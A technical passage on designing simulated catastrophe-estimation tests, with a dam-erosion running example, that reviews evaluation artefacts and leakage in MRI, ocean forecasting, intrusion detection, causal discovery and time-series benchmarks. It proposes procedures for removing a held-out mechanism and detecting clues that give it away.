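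Even after a complete deletion, the training and test worlds may share the rest of the program, including the grid for calculating seepage, the time step and the formula for how drains clog. Researchers who work on inverse problems call a similar mistake the inverse crime. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, defines it as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients both to generate data and to invert them. He adds that Colton and Kress called the practice trivial and therefore something to avoid.

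Suppose an engineer wants to find loose soil inside a dam from water pressures measured at twenty points, and she tests her method on simulated pressures. If the simulation and the method use the same grid, they make the same errors. The errors cancel, so the method looks more accurate than it would be on a real dam, where the measured pressures don't contain the grid's errors.

A study of medical imaging measured how large such an effect can be. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records spatial frequencies, which software turns into an image. A full recording takes a long time, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from a partial recording. Because raw recordings are scarce, researchers often download finished images, convert them back into frequencies, hide most of the frequencies and test whether an algorithm can restore the image.

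Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) explain in *Implicit data crimes* that scanners and databases have already processed the images, often without the researchers knowing. Many scanners pad the recording with zeros to make a larger image, which leaves the real information in the middle of the converted data, where the usual sampling patterns are densest. When the padding doubled the recording's dimensions, patterns that nominally kept 17% of the data gave the algorithms 24% or 38% of the real information, depending on the pattern.

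The team took raw knee scans, processed them in controlled ways, and trained and tested three kinds of reconstruction algorithm on each version. Padding to double size, often the default in commercial scanners, lowered the measured error by 26% to 42%, although the algorithms were no better. JPEG compression also lowered the error, in one example by 30% with no visible difference in the image. The problem didn't show up in the error score because the reference images had gone through the same processing. Algorithms trained on processed data produced worse reconstructions when the team applied them to unprocessed data.

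A simulated dam has the same weakness, because its builders use the simulator both to produce the training data and to calculate the true failure rate. If the simulator checks the gradient only once a month, short peaks will be missing from both. An estimator that has learned to ignore short peaks will then match the "true" rate. The MRI percentages don't carry over to the dam, because filling in missing measurements is a different task from inferring an unseen cause. But in both cases the score doesn't reveal the error, because the training data and the reference answer share it.

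### Identical twins in ocean and weather experiments

Weather and ocean scientists also use simulated truth, to find out whether a new instrument would improve forecasts before they pay for it. They treat one model run as the truth, sample artificial observations from it, feed these to a forecasting model, and measure how close the forecast comes to the truth. The experiment is an *identical twin* if the truth and the forecast come from the same model with different starting conditions or outside influences, and a *nonidentical twin* if they come from different models.

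Yu, Fennel and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*, compared the two approaches directly for the Gulf of Mexico, which they believe nobody had done for the ocean before. Both approaches used the same forecasting model. In the nonidentical twin, the truth came from a different ocean model. In the identical twin, it came from the forecasting model itself, with a different starting state, boundary conditions shifted by 14 days and simplified winds. They then measured how much satellite observations of the sea surface reduced the forecasting model's error.

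| Quantity | Error removed, identical twin | Error removed, nonidentical twin |
|---|---|---|
| Sea surface height | 59% | 51% |
| Temperature | 45% | 29% |
| Current velocity | 46% | 25% |
| Salinity | 21% | 11% |

The identical twin made the satellites look nearly twice as useful for estimating currents and salinity. It also exaggerated how much surface observations improve estimates of deep water. At a depth of 400 metres, these observations removed about 67% of the error in the currents in the identical twin and about 45% in the nonidentical one. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the truth and the forecast sharing the same rules for small-scale motion in the identical twin, so that correcting the large currents largely corrects the small ones too. They also report that the nonidentical results were very similar to those of an earlier experiment with real observations,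 which is a good reason to trust the nonidentical twin more.

Sharing a model can also make measurements look less useful than they are. When Yu and colleagues added many measurements from below the surface, the reduction in salinity error rose from 11% to 23% in the nonidentical twin, but only from 21% to 27% in the identical one. Anyone who planned a budget from the identical twin would have undervalued those instruments. Yu and colleagues make the same claim about temperature, but their figures don't clearly support it, since the error reduction rose by 4 percentage points in the nonidentical twin and 5 in the identical one.

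The identical twin had also passed a recommended realism check, which requires the forecasting model to drift from the simulated truth about as fast as a good model drifts from the real ocean. For sea surface height, the drift from real observations was 0.042 centimetres a day, compared with 0.040 in the identical twin and 0.048 in the nonidentical one, so the biased identical twin came closer to the target. Builders who check that two simulators differ by a realistic amount on one measure may still miss a serious bias.

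In weather forecasting, using the same model for the truth and the forecasts exaggerated the effect of observation errors. *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting* (Privé and Errico, 2013) tested how much these errors matter. When the truth came from another weather model, adding realistic observation errors had little effect on forecast skill. In the identical twin, where the same model produced both, adding them made medium-range forecasts substantially worse. Outside the tropics, errors in the estimated starting state grew by 20% to 25% for temperature and by 40% for wind. An identical twin has no model error, so observation errors make up more of the total forecast error.

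Nobody left out a mechanism in these experiments. The forecasting models also had the shared rules built in, whereas an estimator has to learn a generator's patterns from its output and will probably pick up only some of them. It might still learn that drains in the generator always clog in spring, or that yearly peaks always follow an exact bell curve, and either pattern would help in a test world that uses the same code. The ocean and weather results also suggest that the bias varies too much for builders to correct it by taking a fixed percentage off the score.

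### Testing further from the training generator

Testing an estimator on problems that resemble its training data less and less can show how much it has learned about its generator. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) did this for causal reasoning in *CauSim*. GPT-5 wrote small programs in which variables affect one another, with meaningless names so that general knowledge couldn't help. The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on two kinds of question: what happens if someone sets a variable to a new value, and what would have happened in an observed case if the variable had been different. The model could read the program, and the researchers ran the program to get the right answer.

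| Test problems | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New programs from the same generator | 14.7% | 39.2% | 24.5 |
| Medical programs, also by GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 12.8 |
| Medical problems in plain text (average over ten sizes) | 12.3% | 30.9% | 18.6 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 33.1% | 39.6% | 6.5 |
| ASIA, an existing probability network | 4.0% | 15.5% | 11.5 |
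| CANCER, another such network | 6.5% | 11.5% | 5.0 |
| SURVEY, another such network | 1.0% | 5.5% | 4.5 |

The gains were smaller on the four sets that other people had built, though the decline wasn't steady. The model improved more on medical text than on medical programs, even though it had trained only on programs. On the school problems, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 36.4% for questions about what would have happened, but only from 14.1% to 15.8% for questions about setting a variable.

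These percentages are hard to compare because the problems differ in difficulty, so a comparison with another model on the same problems is more informative. On programs from the training generator, the trained model scored 39.2%, against 25.8% for Qwen3-4B, a newer and slightly larger model without this training. On the medical programs, the trained model scored 31.1% and Qwen3-4B scored 39.6%. Someone who tested only on programs from the training generator would have picked the wrong model for the medical ones.

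Even the outside problems were not completely independent, because Astorga and colleagues used their own prompts to convert them into programs, so part of the format was familiar. The team also trained other copies of the model on programs from a simple hand-written generator, which used a single logical rule to combine each variable's causes. On ASIA, these copies answered 4% or 5% of the "what would have happened" questions correctly, depending on the rule. The untrained model scored 6%, and a copy trained on GPT-5's programs scored 23%. The test had only 100 questions about one network, but the results suggest that what a model learns from a narrow generator may not transfer.

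Astorga and colleagues caution that correct answers don't prove that a model has learned causal mechanisms, since it may rely on templates or wording. Their model could also read every cause in the program, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can infer a missing cause.

Builders can still apply the design to mechanisms the estimator was trained on. Before using the erosion test, they can have it estimate the probability of overtopping in the training simulator, then in a version with a different grid and time step, and finally in a simulator that someone else wrote. Suppose the true rate is 0.001 in all three, but the estimate falls from 0.001 in the first to 0.0002 in the last. The estimator then depends on the training simulator even for a mechanism it was trained on. If its estimate for erosion is also wrong in the last simulator, builders can't tell whether the new mechanism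 or the new simulator caused the error.

### A procedure for removing the mechanism

The steps below combine these lessons with ordinary software practice. No experiment has shown how much leakage each step prevents, so the drawbacks and limits are judgments.

| Step | Cost | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Use separate random streams | Little work, but earlier runs will no longer reproduce exactly | Any trace outside the random numbers |
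| Delete the code instead of disabling it | Two versions to maintain, so builders may have to fix each bug twice | Design choices that never mention erosion, such as an unusually fine grid under the dam |
| Compare outputs with a build that never contained the mechanism | An extra build, and enough simulated years for the comparison | Anything that both builds share |
| Write the test world independently | Nearly the price of a second simulator, plus work to reconcile the two | Simplifications that both authors took from the same textbooks |
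| Strip the shared documentation | A second manual, and less help for trainers who find a bug | What the trainers remember or a pretrained model has read |

The first step is to separate the random streams, because the comparison depends on them. Floods, earthquakes and erosion each get their own generator, seeded from the mechanism's name instead of its position in a list. Removing erosion then leaves every flood and earthquake where it was.

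It helps to delete the definition of the erosion routine before deleting the code that uses it. In many compiled languages, the program will then fail to build until someone removes or changes every use. Languages such as Python often raise an error only when the program reaches the line, so builders also need a text search and tests that run every part of the code. These checks won't find a reward that counts sandy dams twice or a time step that shortens at a gradient of 0.7, because such rules may never refer to erosion. To find them, someone has to read the simulator's rules and ask why each one exists.

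The best build to compare against is one from before anyone added erosion, which the project's version history may still contain. Otherwise, a programmer who hasn't seen the erosion code can write one from the specification. With separate streams and the same seeds, this build and the one with erosion deleted should produce identical files under training conditions. Any difference needs an explanation. Some differences will be harmless, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, and a sensitive simulation can magnify a difference in the last digit.

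If exact agreement isn't possible, builders can compare distributions, which finds large traces quickly. An unfiltered build with no ceiling on the gradient has about a 95% chance of producing at least one peak above 1.0 in 750 dam-years, so a data set of that length with no such peak suggests that someone has discarded runs. Small traces take far more data. Builders would need about 160,000 independent dam-years from each build to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation in average crest height at the usual 5% significance level.

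Only an independently written test world addresses the inverse crime directly, so builders should not drop it just because it takes the most work. Its author should work from the written specification, preferably on a separate team and with a different method for calculating seepage. But the two programs still have to agree on the permitted laws. If the second program's gradients are 3% higher, the erosion rate rises from 0.004 to about 0.0064, and even a perfect estimate based on the training world will be too low by a factor of 1.6. A 1% difference raises the rate to only about 0.0048, still within the specification's reference range. So before anyone adds erosion to the test world, both programs should calculate seepage for the same dams, and their results should agree to within about 1%.

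Full independence is hard to achieve. Even in Yu and colleagues' nonidentical twin experiment, the forecasting model took its starting state and boundary conditions from the same ocean model that supplied the truth. Builders should list everything the two dam simulators share, including soil tables, rainfall data and software libraries, and check whether any of it depends on erosion.

The documentation includes code comments, error messages, settings files, the names of automated tests and the version history. A test called "piping_breach" reveals the mechanism just as a chapter on erosion would. Cutting passages from an existing manual can also leave a trace, such as a jump from section 4.2 to 4.4. It is safer to write a new manual from the permitted knowledge and give the trainers a copy of the code without its version history.

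## Finding features that give the mechanism away

Some of the measurements the estimator uses can still indicate erosion after every line of erosion code is deleted, because they can act as proxies for a mechanism that nobody recorded.

- A *precursor* comes before the catastrophe and helps to cause it, as rising seepage does for erosion.
- *Shared intermediate damage* is a state that several mechanisms lead to. Earthquakes and erosion can both leave cavities in an embankment. If the training files list cavities in years without an earthquake, something else must have made them, and high seepage in the same years suggests what.
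- *Accidents of assembly* come from how the builders put the simulation together. If they gave each dam forty seepage sensors and four of every other kind, the layout points to seepage whatever the readings are.

### A leak in training and an artefact in the test

The sensor layout reaches the estimator during training, so it is leakage in the sense defined earlier. Other accidents appear only in the test.

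Suppose the builders test on 100 dams, 50 where erosion can act and 50 controls where it can't. The erosion dams come from a newer version of the program, which writes water pressures to three decimal places instead of two. No training file has three decimals, so the training signal may contain no leak at all. But the estimator may tend to raise its estimate whenever a file looks unfamiliar. If it gives 0.0015 for ordinary files and 0.006 for unfamiliar ones, its average absolute error over the 100 dams is about 0.04. On this logarithmic scale, missing erosion entirely in a dam gives an error of 1.30. If all the files had two decimals, the estimator would give 0.0015 for every dam, and its average absolute error would be 0.65.

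Both accidents inflate the score. Builders can find the sensor layout before any estimator exists by checking whether the training data change with the choice of held-out mechanism. To find the extra decimal, they have to compare test dams where the mechanism can act with test dams where it can't.

### One byte of each packet

The clearest example of a test artefact comes from computer security. An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything else, so in principle it can catch new kinds of attack. To test such systems, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the network of an Air Force base for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and in 1999 produced five weeks of traffic. Weeks 1 and 3 had no attacks, and week 2 had 43 labelled attacks for developers to practise on. Weeks 4 and 5 had 201 attacks of 58 types, 40 of which were new. Eight organisations entered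 18 systems, and the best four found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with at most 100 false alarms.

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It reads only one byte of each packet that opens a connection to a machine inside the network. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur. During testing it raises an alarm at any value it hasn't recorded, unless another such value appeared in the previous minute. They trained it on week 3 and tested it on traffic from weeks 4 and 5 that contained evidence of 177 attacks. Then they mixed in real traffic from a university server and repeated the test.

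| Byte the detector reads | Attacks found / false alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks found / false alarms, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Packet lifetime | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

A detector that used only the third byte of the sender's address found 45% of the attacks in the simulated traffic but none in the mixed traffic. The 45% detection rate would have been competitive with the top systems of 1999.

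The detector learned only from attack-free traffic, but Mahoney and Chan used labelled attacks to choose which bytes it would examine. They first trained it on week 1, tested it on the 43 labelled attacks of week 2, and kept the bytes that found at least one attack for every ten false alarms. A tuning choice like this is part of the training signal. Those 43 attacks were enough to identify bytes that also worked on later attacks, most of them of new types.

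The address bytes helped expose attacks because new outside addresses rarely appeared in the background traffic. In weeks 1 and 3, only 29 outside addresses opened connections, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. An attacker at a new address therefore stood out, even when the target was a public web server, where new visitors are normal. The university server, by contrast, received connections from 24,924 addresses, 45% of which appeared in only one session.

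The packet lifetime is a counter that drops by one at each router, so that lost packets eventually expire. In the simulation, hostile packets had a lifetime one lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because attacks and background traffic came from different physical machines, even where both used the same address. Seven unrelated attacks had lifetimes of 253 or 126, values that never occurred in the training traffic, so a detector could catch all seven without learning how they worked.

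### What the real traffic repaired

Mahoney and Chan combined each hour of simulated traffic with an hour of real traffic. For the one-byte detector, they changed only the timestamps. If some feature takes $r_S$ different values in the simulated traffic and $r_R$ in the real traffic, the number in the mixture, $r_M$, satisfies

$$\max(r_S, r_R) \le r_M \le r_S + r_R .$$

When real traffic is much more varied than simulated traffic, a mixture of the two is about as varied as the real traffic. Packet lifetimes took 9 values in the simulation and 177 in the real traffic, so after mixing, an unusual lifetime no longer identified an attack.

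The first byte of the address still detected one attack, neptune, which floods a server from forged addresses in an unassigned range. Forging addresses is part of how neptune works, so forged addresses would probably show up in an attack on a real network too.

Mixing in real traffic can't fix a feature that varies little in that traffic. The university data came from one server, so it added only one destination address to the simulation's 16. It also contained no telnet logins and very few FTP file transfers. Mahoney and Chan couldn't test whether these features were artefacts. They also had to alter some detectors, or the real data, to stop the detectors from treating real and simulated traffic separately.

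Mahoney and Chan then ran five full detection systems, four of them their own, and counted a detection as legitimate if the nature of the attack explained it. LERAD, which learns rules about connections, found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic, 49 of them legitimately. In the mixed traffic it found 30, 25 of them legitimately. Mixing in real traffic raised the legitimate share of detections in all five systems, but it also reduced the number of legitimate detections in all five, by about half for LERAD. Mahoney and Chan call their criteria somewhat subjective. Their real traffic came from a single site and contained some attacks of its own, which could have hidden a few of the simulated ones.

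This is probably the closest parallel to a held-out mechanism test among the neighbouring fields, because the detectors had to respond to something missing from their training. However, an intrusion detector only has to flag anomalies, while the estimator has to output a probability, so an artefact helps only if the estimator converts it into roughly the right probability. The remedy also carries over only partly. Builders can't mix real dams into a synthetic world, because nobody knows the real dams' failure rates. They can add noise from real sensors to the simulated readings, and they should generate erosion dams and controls with the same program, machines and output settings.

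### Variances that reveal what causes what

Even a carefully built simulation can also give answers away through its mathematics. Causal discovery methods work out from data which variables cause which. Researchers usually test them on simulated data, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that in such data, effects tend to have higher variance than their causes, meaning their values spread more widely around the average.

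One of their examples has three variables:

$$A = N_A, \qquad B = A + N_B, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(A + B) + N_C .$$

The noise terms $N_A$, $N_B$ and $N_C$ are independent and have variances 4, 3 and 1. The variance of $B$ is 4 + 3 = 7. Substituting for $A$ and $B$ gives $C = (2N_A + N_B)/\sqrt{2} + N_C$, whose variance is (4 × 4 + 3)/2 + 1 = 10.5. Sorting the variables by variance gives the correct causal order, $A$, $B$, $C$, although the noise gets smaller at each step. If $A$ were recorded in centimetres instead of metres, its variance would be 40,000 and sorting would put $A$ last.

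In simulations by Reisach and colleagues, on average more than 94% of causal paths led from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Their deliberately simple baseline sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods. When the team rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse. In a real data set on protein signalling, only about 57% of paths followed the pattern, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

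Rescaling removes this clue but leaves others. *R²* is the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can predict, and a change of units doesn't affect it. In the three-variable example it also rises along the causal order:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Variance after rescaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R², before and after rescaling | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) used R² as a second simple baseline. The 2021 paper had already found a related pattern in chains where each variable causes the next. For three-variable chains, sorting by variance gave the right direction 97.5% of the time on raw data and 50% on rescaled data. Picking the direction in which correlations strengthen was right 73% of the time on the rescaled data, and 97% for ten-variable chains.

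Several groups then designed better generators. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that the R² pattern is harder to prevent than the variance pattern, and offers a way of drawing parameters that weakens it. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales each variable during the simulation instead of at the end. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) proposes another generator. It also cites two real data sets, one on river flow and one from a controlled physical device, that lie at opposite extremes on both measures, so it isn't obvious what a realistic pattern would look like.

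Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, tested four generators that remove the variance clue and found another clue in the shape of the causal network. If $X$ and $Y$ independently cause $Z$, then $Z$ is correlated with both, while $X$ and $Y$ are each correlated only with $Z$, so counting correlations identifies $Z$ as the effect. In theory this count never falls along the causal order, and in commonly simulated random networks it usually rises. For sparse networks and some of the generators, sorting variables by this count did nearly as well as the best algorithm tested. As an alternative, the paper suggests simulating networks with feedback over time, where the counts even out if the simulation runs long enough. All its experiments used linear models.

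These results concern causal order, not failure probability, so they don't show how much such a leak would improve an estimator's score. But a simulated dam can have the same patterns. If the builders draw the strength of every causal link from the same range, variables closer to the failure will tend to vary more. An estimator could learn from overtopping and earthquakes that the variable with the largest spread is the dangerous one, then apply that rule to seepage. The history of these generators also suggests that removing only the clues already identified is not enough.

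### A crash learned from other markets

Leaving a series out of training doesn't remove an event that also affected other series. This has become a problem for time-series foundation models, which train on large collections of data and then forecast series they have never seen. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, tested this with the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small model from scratch on each of two almost identical collections, both without the S&P 500, the American share index the model later had to forecast. Seven other share indices stopped in December 2019 in one collection but continued through 2020, including the crash, in the other.

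The model that had seen the crash in other markets forecast it better in eight of ten runs. Its average error up to 1 May was about 190, against 217 for the other model. After that, the errors were almost equal, at 108.3 and 108.7, which suggests that the advantage came from seeing the crash and not from having more data. Only 7 of the 484 training series contained information about the crash. The evidence is modest, because even if neither model had an advantage, the one that had seen the crash would win at least eight of ten runs about one time in 18.

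Meyer and colleagues also describe a larger effect in an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. A model trained without the metro's passenger numbers forecast them with 43% less error when its data on buses, roads and trains covered the test period. Nearly all of those series moved closely with the metro, which made the leak unusually easy to exploit. Meyer and colleagues say the size of the effect in full-scale foundation models is unknown.

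For a dam, the leak could reveal the erosion rate itself. Suppose the dataset's builders let erosion happen and discard the record of every dam it destroys, but keep the record of the reservoir downstream of each one. Each failure sends a wave into that reservoir. In 10,000 dam-years, about 40 waves would not be explained by a flood or earthquake, and dividing 40 by 10,000 gives the erosion rate of 0.004 per dam-year.

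Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data that is later than all the training data. Builders of a synthetic world can do better, because they control what the dams share. They can generate separate weather and earthquakes for the test world from new random numbers. If they discard runs, they should discard the whole river system, not just the dam that failed.

### Testing one feature at a time

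Builders can search for such clues with detectors too simple to reason about dams. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) did this for its own benchmark of simulated time series, after questions from reviewers. It compared DYNOTEARS, the best method on the benchmark, with a baseline that sorts variables by variance and a version of that baseline that orders them randomly. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of true causal links a method finds with the share of its reported links that are true.

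| Method | Raw data | Rescaled data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sort by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Sorting by variance scored 0.81 on the rescaled data, but a random order did almost as well, because many of the links run forward in time and their direction is already known. The random order is an essential control because, without it, the 0.81 might suggest that sorting by variance still worked. Ferdous and Gani also found that the variance clue made no difference to methods that ignore scale. A feature can therefore inflate one estimator's score without changing another's, so builders should test the data directly and not rely on a single estimator.

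To look for training leaks in the dam world, the builders generate many small training sets, drawing the held-out mechanism at random from the four candidates each time. They then train a detector to name the mechanism from one feature, such as the number of seepage sensors, and test it on 100 fresh sets. A useless detector gets 25 right on average, but if the builders test 200 features, each with its own detector, about nine useless detectors will get 33 or more right by luck. A threshold of 42 is safer, because the chance that any of the 200 reaches it by luck is at most about 3%.

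To look for test artefacts, the builders use a detector like Mahoney and Chan's, which records the values of one feature in the training files and flags any new values in the test files. If it flags more values for erosion dams than for controls, the feature helps identify the mechanism, and the builders need to find out why. They should run this check on a separate batch of dams and not share the results with the trainers.

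A detector that tests one feature at a time can miss clues that come from a combination of features. For example, the number of seepage sensors might reveal the mechanism only when divided by the height of the dam. Two hundred features form 19,900 pairs, which is few enough to test, though the threshold has to rise again. A strong classifier trained on all the features can catch more complicated combinations, but it is harder to tell which features it used.

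The next step is to remove suspect features and retrain the estimator. Builders should remove related features together. Each of the four bytes of the sender's address could be used alone to detect at least 64 attacks, so removing one would have left three good substitutes. Without retraining, the estimator may react to the blank column in the test because that column was never blank in training.

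Some features can't be removed, such as the sensor layout, which every dam needs. Builders can instead randomize these features for each dam, independently of the held-out mechanism, and rerun the test. The physics is the same, so the true failure probability is still 0.0055. If the estimate drops from 0.0050 to 0.0018 when only the sensor layout changes, most of its earlier accuracy came from the layout.

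### When the clue is a real cause

Seepage will fail many of these checks because it differs between erosion dams and controls and because removing it makes the estimate worse. But seepage is also a cause of erosion, so an estimator without information about it has no basis for inferring the risk.

Mahoney and Chan's criteria are a starting point. They accepted a detection as legitimate if the attack itself required the unusual feature. For example, they accepted detections based on a new sender's address if the attack forges addresses, but not if it sends a harmful request to a public web server. By the same reasoning, seepage is a genuine precursor, because erosion can't happen without water moving through the soil, however the simulator is written. The number of sensors is an artefact, because it doesn't affect how fast a dam erodes. Cloudy water is neither a precursor nor an artefact,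 because it means mild erosion has already begun.

A genuine precursor can still give the mechanism away through how the builders record it. They should record water pressure, gate movements and the slopes above the reservoir in as much detail as seepage, so that the level of detail doesn't point to one candidate. This makes the simulated dams less realistic if engineers put more instruments where they expect trouble, but a realistic layout would give the estimator the engineers' knowledge.

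Even with equal records, an estimator can use seepage only as a warning sign. In the example specification, the gradient stays below 0.8 in training but sometimes exceeds 1.0 in the test world. An estimator that raises its estimate at any unfamiliar reading will therefore do well on the erosion dams without having learned why the gradient matters.

The builders can detect this by keeping the seepage records the same and changing the soil. With the simplified dam's gradients, soil that starts to move at a gradient of 1.0 erodes at a rate of 0.004 a year. The rate is about 0.017 for soil that moves at 0.9 and about 0.00075 for soil that moves at 1.1, a difference of a factor of about 23. An estimator that only reacts to high seepage will give the same estimate for all three soils, while one that compares the gradient with the strength of the soil will follow the true rate. For the same reason,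 the control dams should have seepage as high as in the erosion dams but soil too strong to move.

Removing the precursor is still useful as a check for leaks. Without the seepage and drain records, the permitted knowledge no longer determines the erosion rate, so a careful estimator's answer should become much less certain. If the answer stays between 0.0035 and 0.0048 across many retrained copies, the estimator is probably drawing on another leaked feature or on information it contained before training began.

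## Choosing parameter ranges and test worlds without giving away the answer

Even when the code and records contain no clues about the held-out mechanism, the builders must decide how high the water pressure may rise in training, which soils to include and which dams the estimator will have to judge. Because the builders know the mechanism, their choices can reveal it even when those choices look neutral to everyone else.

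### When danger starts where the data stop

Suppose a simulator describes seepage by pore pressure, the pressure of the water between the soil grains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erosion begins at 0.80. To keep erosion out of training, the builders draw the training values evenly from 0 to 0.79. Nothing erodes, so they have no runs to discard.

On average, the highest of 1,000 such values falls short of 0.79 by 0.79/1,001, or about 0.0008, so the data locate the cutoff to within about 0.001. An estimator that has learned that danger starts where the data stop can estimate the threshold without using any soil mechanics. Suppose the test dam's highest pressure each year follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.113, which makes the true erosion rate 0.004 a year. Using 0.79 as the threshold gives 0.0051, only about 1.3 times the true rate.

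The estimator could learn this rule from practice tests on other mechanisms if the builders stopped just short of the threshold each time. A wider margin doesn't help if it is always the same. The example specification caps the gradient at 0.8 for soil that moves at 1.0, so an estimator that has learned this ratio can divide any cap by 0.8 to find the threshold. Cleaner drains remove the sharp cutoff, but builders who choose the drains with the threshold in mind still leave a weaker clue to its location.

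The remedy is to draw cutoffs independently of thresholds. This is slightly awkward, because the cutoff must stay below the threshold to prevent erosion in training. Suppose the threshold can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0.

| How the builders set the cutoff | What 1,000 values reveal about the threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 below the threshold | About 8 bits | None, which is why it is tempting |
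| Draw both evenly from 0.5 to 1.0, and redraw both if the cutoff is higher | At most 0.44 bits | Some training data stop far below the threshold |
| Draw the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.5 | Nothing | All training data stop at 0.5 or lower, so the estimator has to extrapolate further |

Eight bits can halve the range of possible thresholds eight times, shrinking its width from 0.5 to about 0.002. The 0.44 bits in the second row barely count as a leak, because dams that survive every pressure up to the cutoff are legitimate evidence that erosion starts above it.

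Builders should also include worlds where nothing new happens beyond the end of the range. For instance, the soil in half of the test dams could be too strong to erode at any pressure. An estimator that infers erosion from where the range ends would answer about 0.0066 for every dam, counting overtopping and earthquakes. Its logarithmic error would be about 0.2 for dams that can erode, where the true value is 0.0055, and about 1.5 for the rest, where it is 0.0015. The average error would be about 0.8, which is worse than the 0.65 from giving any fixed answer between the two true values. Including these worlds doubles the number of test worlds needed for the same number of erosion dams.

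It also helps to cap variables that belong to the other candidates, such as the load on the spillway gate, so that a cap doesn't single out seepage. *FoundCause* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a model that learns from synthetic data to tell causes from effects. The data generator adds noise, rounding and other flaws to causes and effects alike, so that no flaw by itself indicates which is which.

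### A constant answer can look like skill

The choice of test worlds can give away the answer even if the training data are perfect. Suppose the true failure probabilities in all test worlds lie between 0.001 and 0.01, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. An estimator that always outputs 0.0032, the middle of that scale, is wrong by a factor of only about 1.8 on average (as a geometric mean) and never by more than 3.2, without using any information about the mechanisms. Its average logarithmic error is 0.58, well below the 1.30 error from missing erosion in the original dam.

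For probabilities spread this way, the average error depends only on the ratio $R$ between the highest and the lowest:

$$\text{average error factor} = R^{1/4}.$$

| True probabilities | Best constant answer | Average error factor | Largest error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0032 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.0032 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 0.00001 to 0.5 | 0.0022 | 15 | 224 |

With the true answers for only 20 practice worlds from the first range, trainers could typically estimate the constant to within 16%.

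Builders can end up with a narrow range for sensible reasons. Rare failures take a long time to simulate, and very frequent ones, such as a dam failing every third year, look unrealistic. Some benchmarks narrow the range on purpose. *ABD* (2026), a test of how well AI models find rules that explain exceptions, accepts a held-out world only if two measures of the reference solution fall within the range of the worlds the model has already seen. This suits its aim of testing models on new cases of a familiar kind. In a catastrophe test, the same filter would reveal roughly what the answer is to the estimator.

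Including worlds with near-zero and very high risk makes giving the same answer for every world a much worse strategy. But measuring a rate of one in a million per year to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or 100 million simulated years, unless the builders can calculate the rate from the rules. A logarithmic score is also undefined when the true probability is zero, so the builders have to set a floor, for instance by treating everything below one in a million as one in a million.

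Scoring a constant answer as a baseline takes almost no work, so builders should always do it. They should pick the best constant after seeing the true answers, which makes the baseline as strong as possible. If the estimator's average error factor is 1.5 and the constant's is 1.8, the logarithmic errors are 0.41 and 0.59, so the estimator removes only about 30% of the baseline's error.

A second useful baseline multiplies the risk from the known mechanisms by a constant. If the held-out mechanism always supplies about three quarters of the total risk, as erosion does in the original dam, multiplying by 3.7 gives almost exactly the right total every time.

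ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules AI agents have to discover, has a similar safeguard. Its designers test each game with random play, which should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The easy opening levels are exempt, and random play beats one of them once in 355 tries.

### Settings, ranges and favourite mechanisms

Builders can give away the answer when they choose which variables to make adjustable, because they don't think of this as a choice about the mechanism. A builder who expects to study erosion will add settings for soil type, drain condition and filter thickness, but leave gate friction fixed. Seepage then varies from dam to dam in the training data while the gates are all identical, which points to seepage as the answer. Builders can avoid this by giving each candidate mechanism the same number of settings and varying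 all of them, though they then have to model gates and valley slopes in detail that most of their tests won't use.

Benchmarks for causal discovery show how a harmless-looking parameter range can give away the answer. When $A$ causes $B$, researchers commonly draw the size of the weight linking them uniformly from 0.5 to 2. Two thirds of that range lies above 1, and any such weight gives $B$ a larger variance than $A$. Reisach and colleagues calculate that sorting by variance therefore puts such a pair in the right causal order at least two thirds of the time, and more than 93% of the time if nothing causes $A$. They also recall a competition on simulated climate data in which the size of the regression coefficients indicated where causal links existed, and ordinary regression beat the specialised causal methods.

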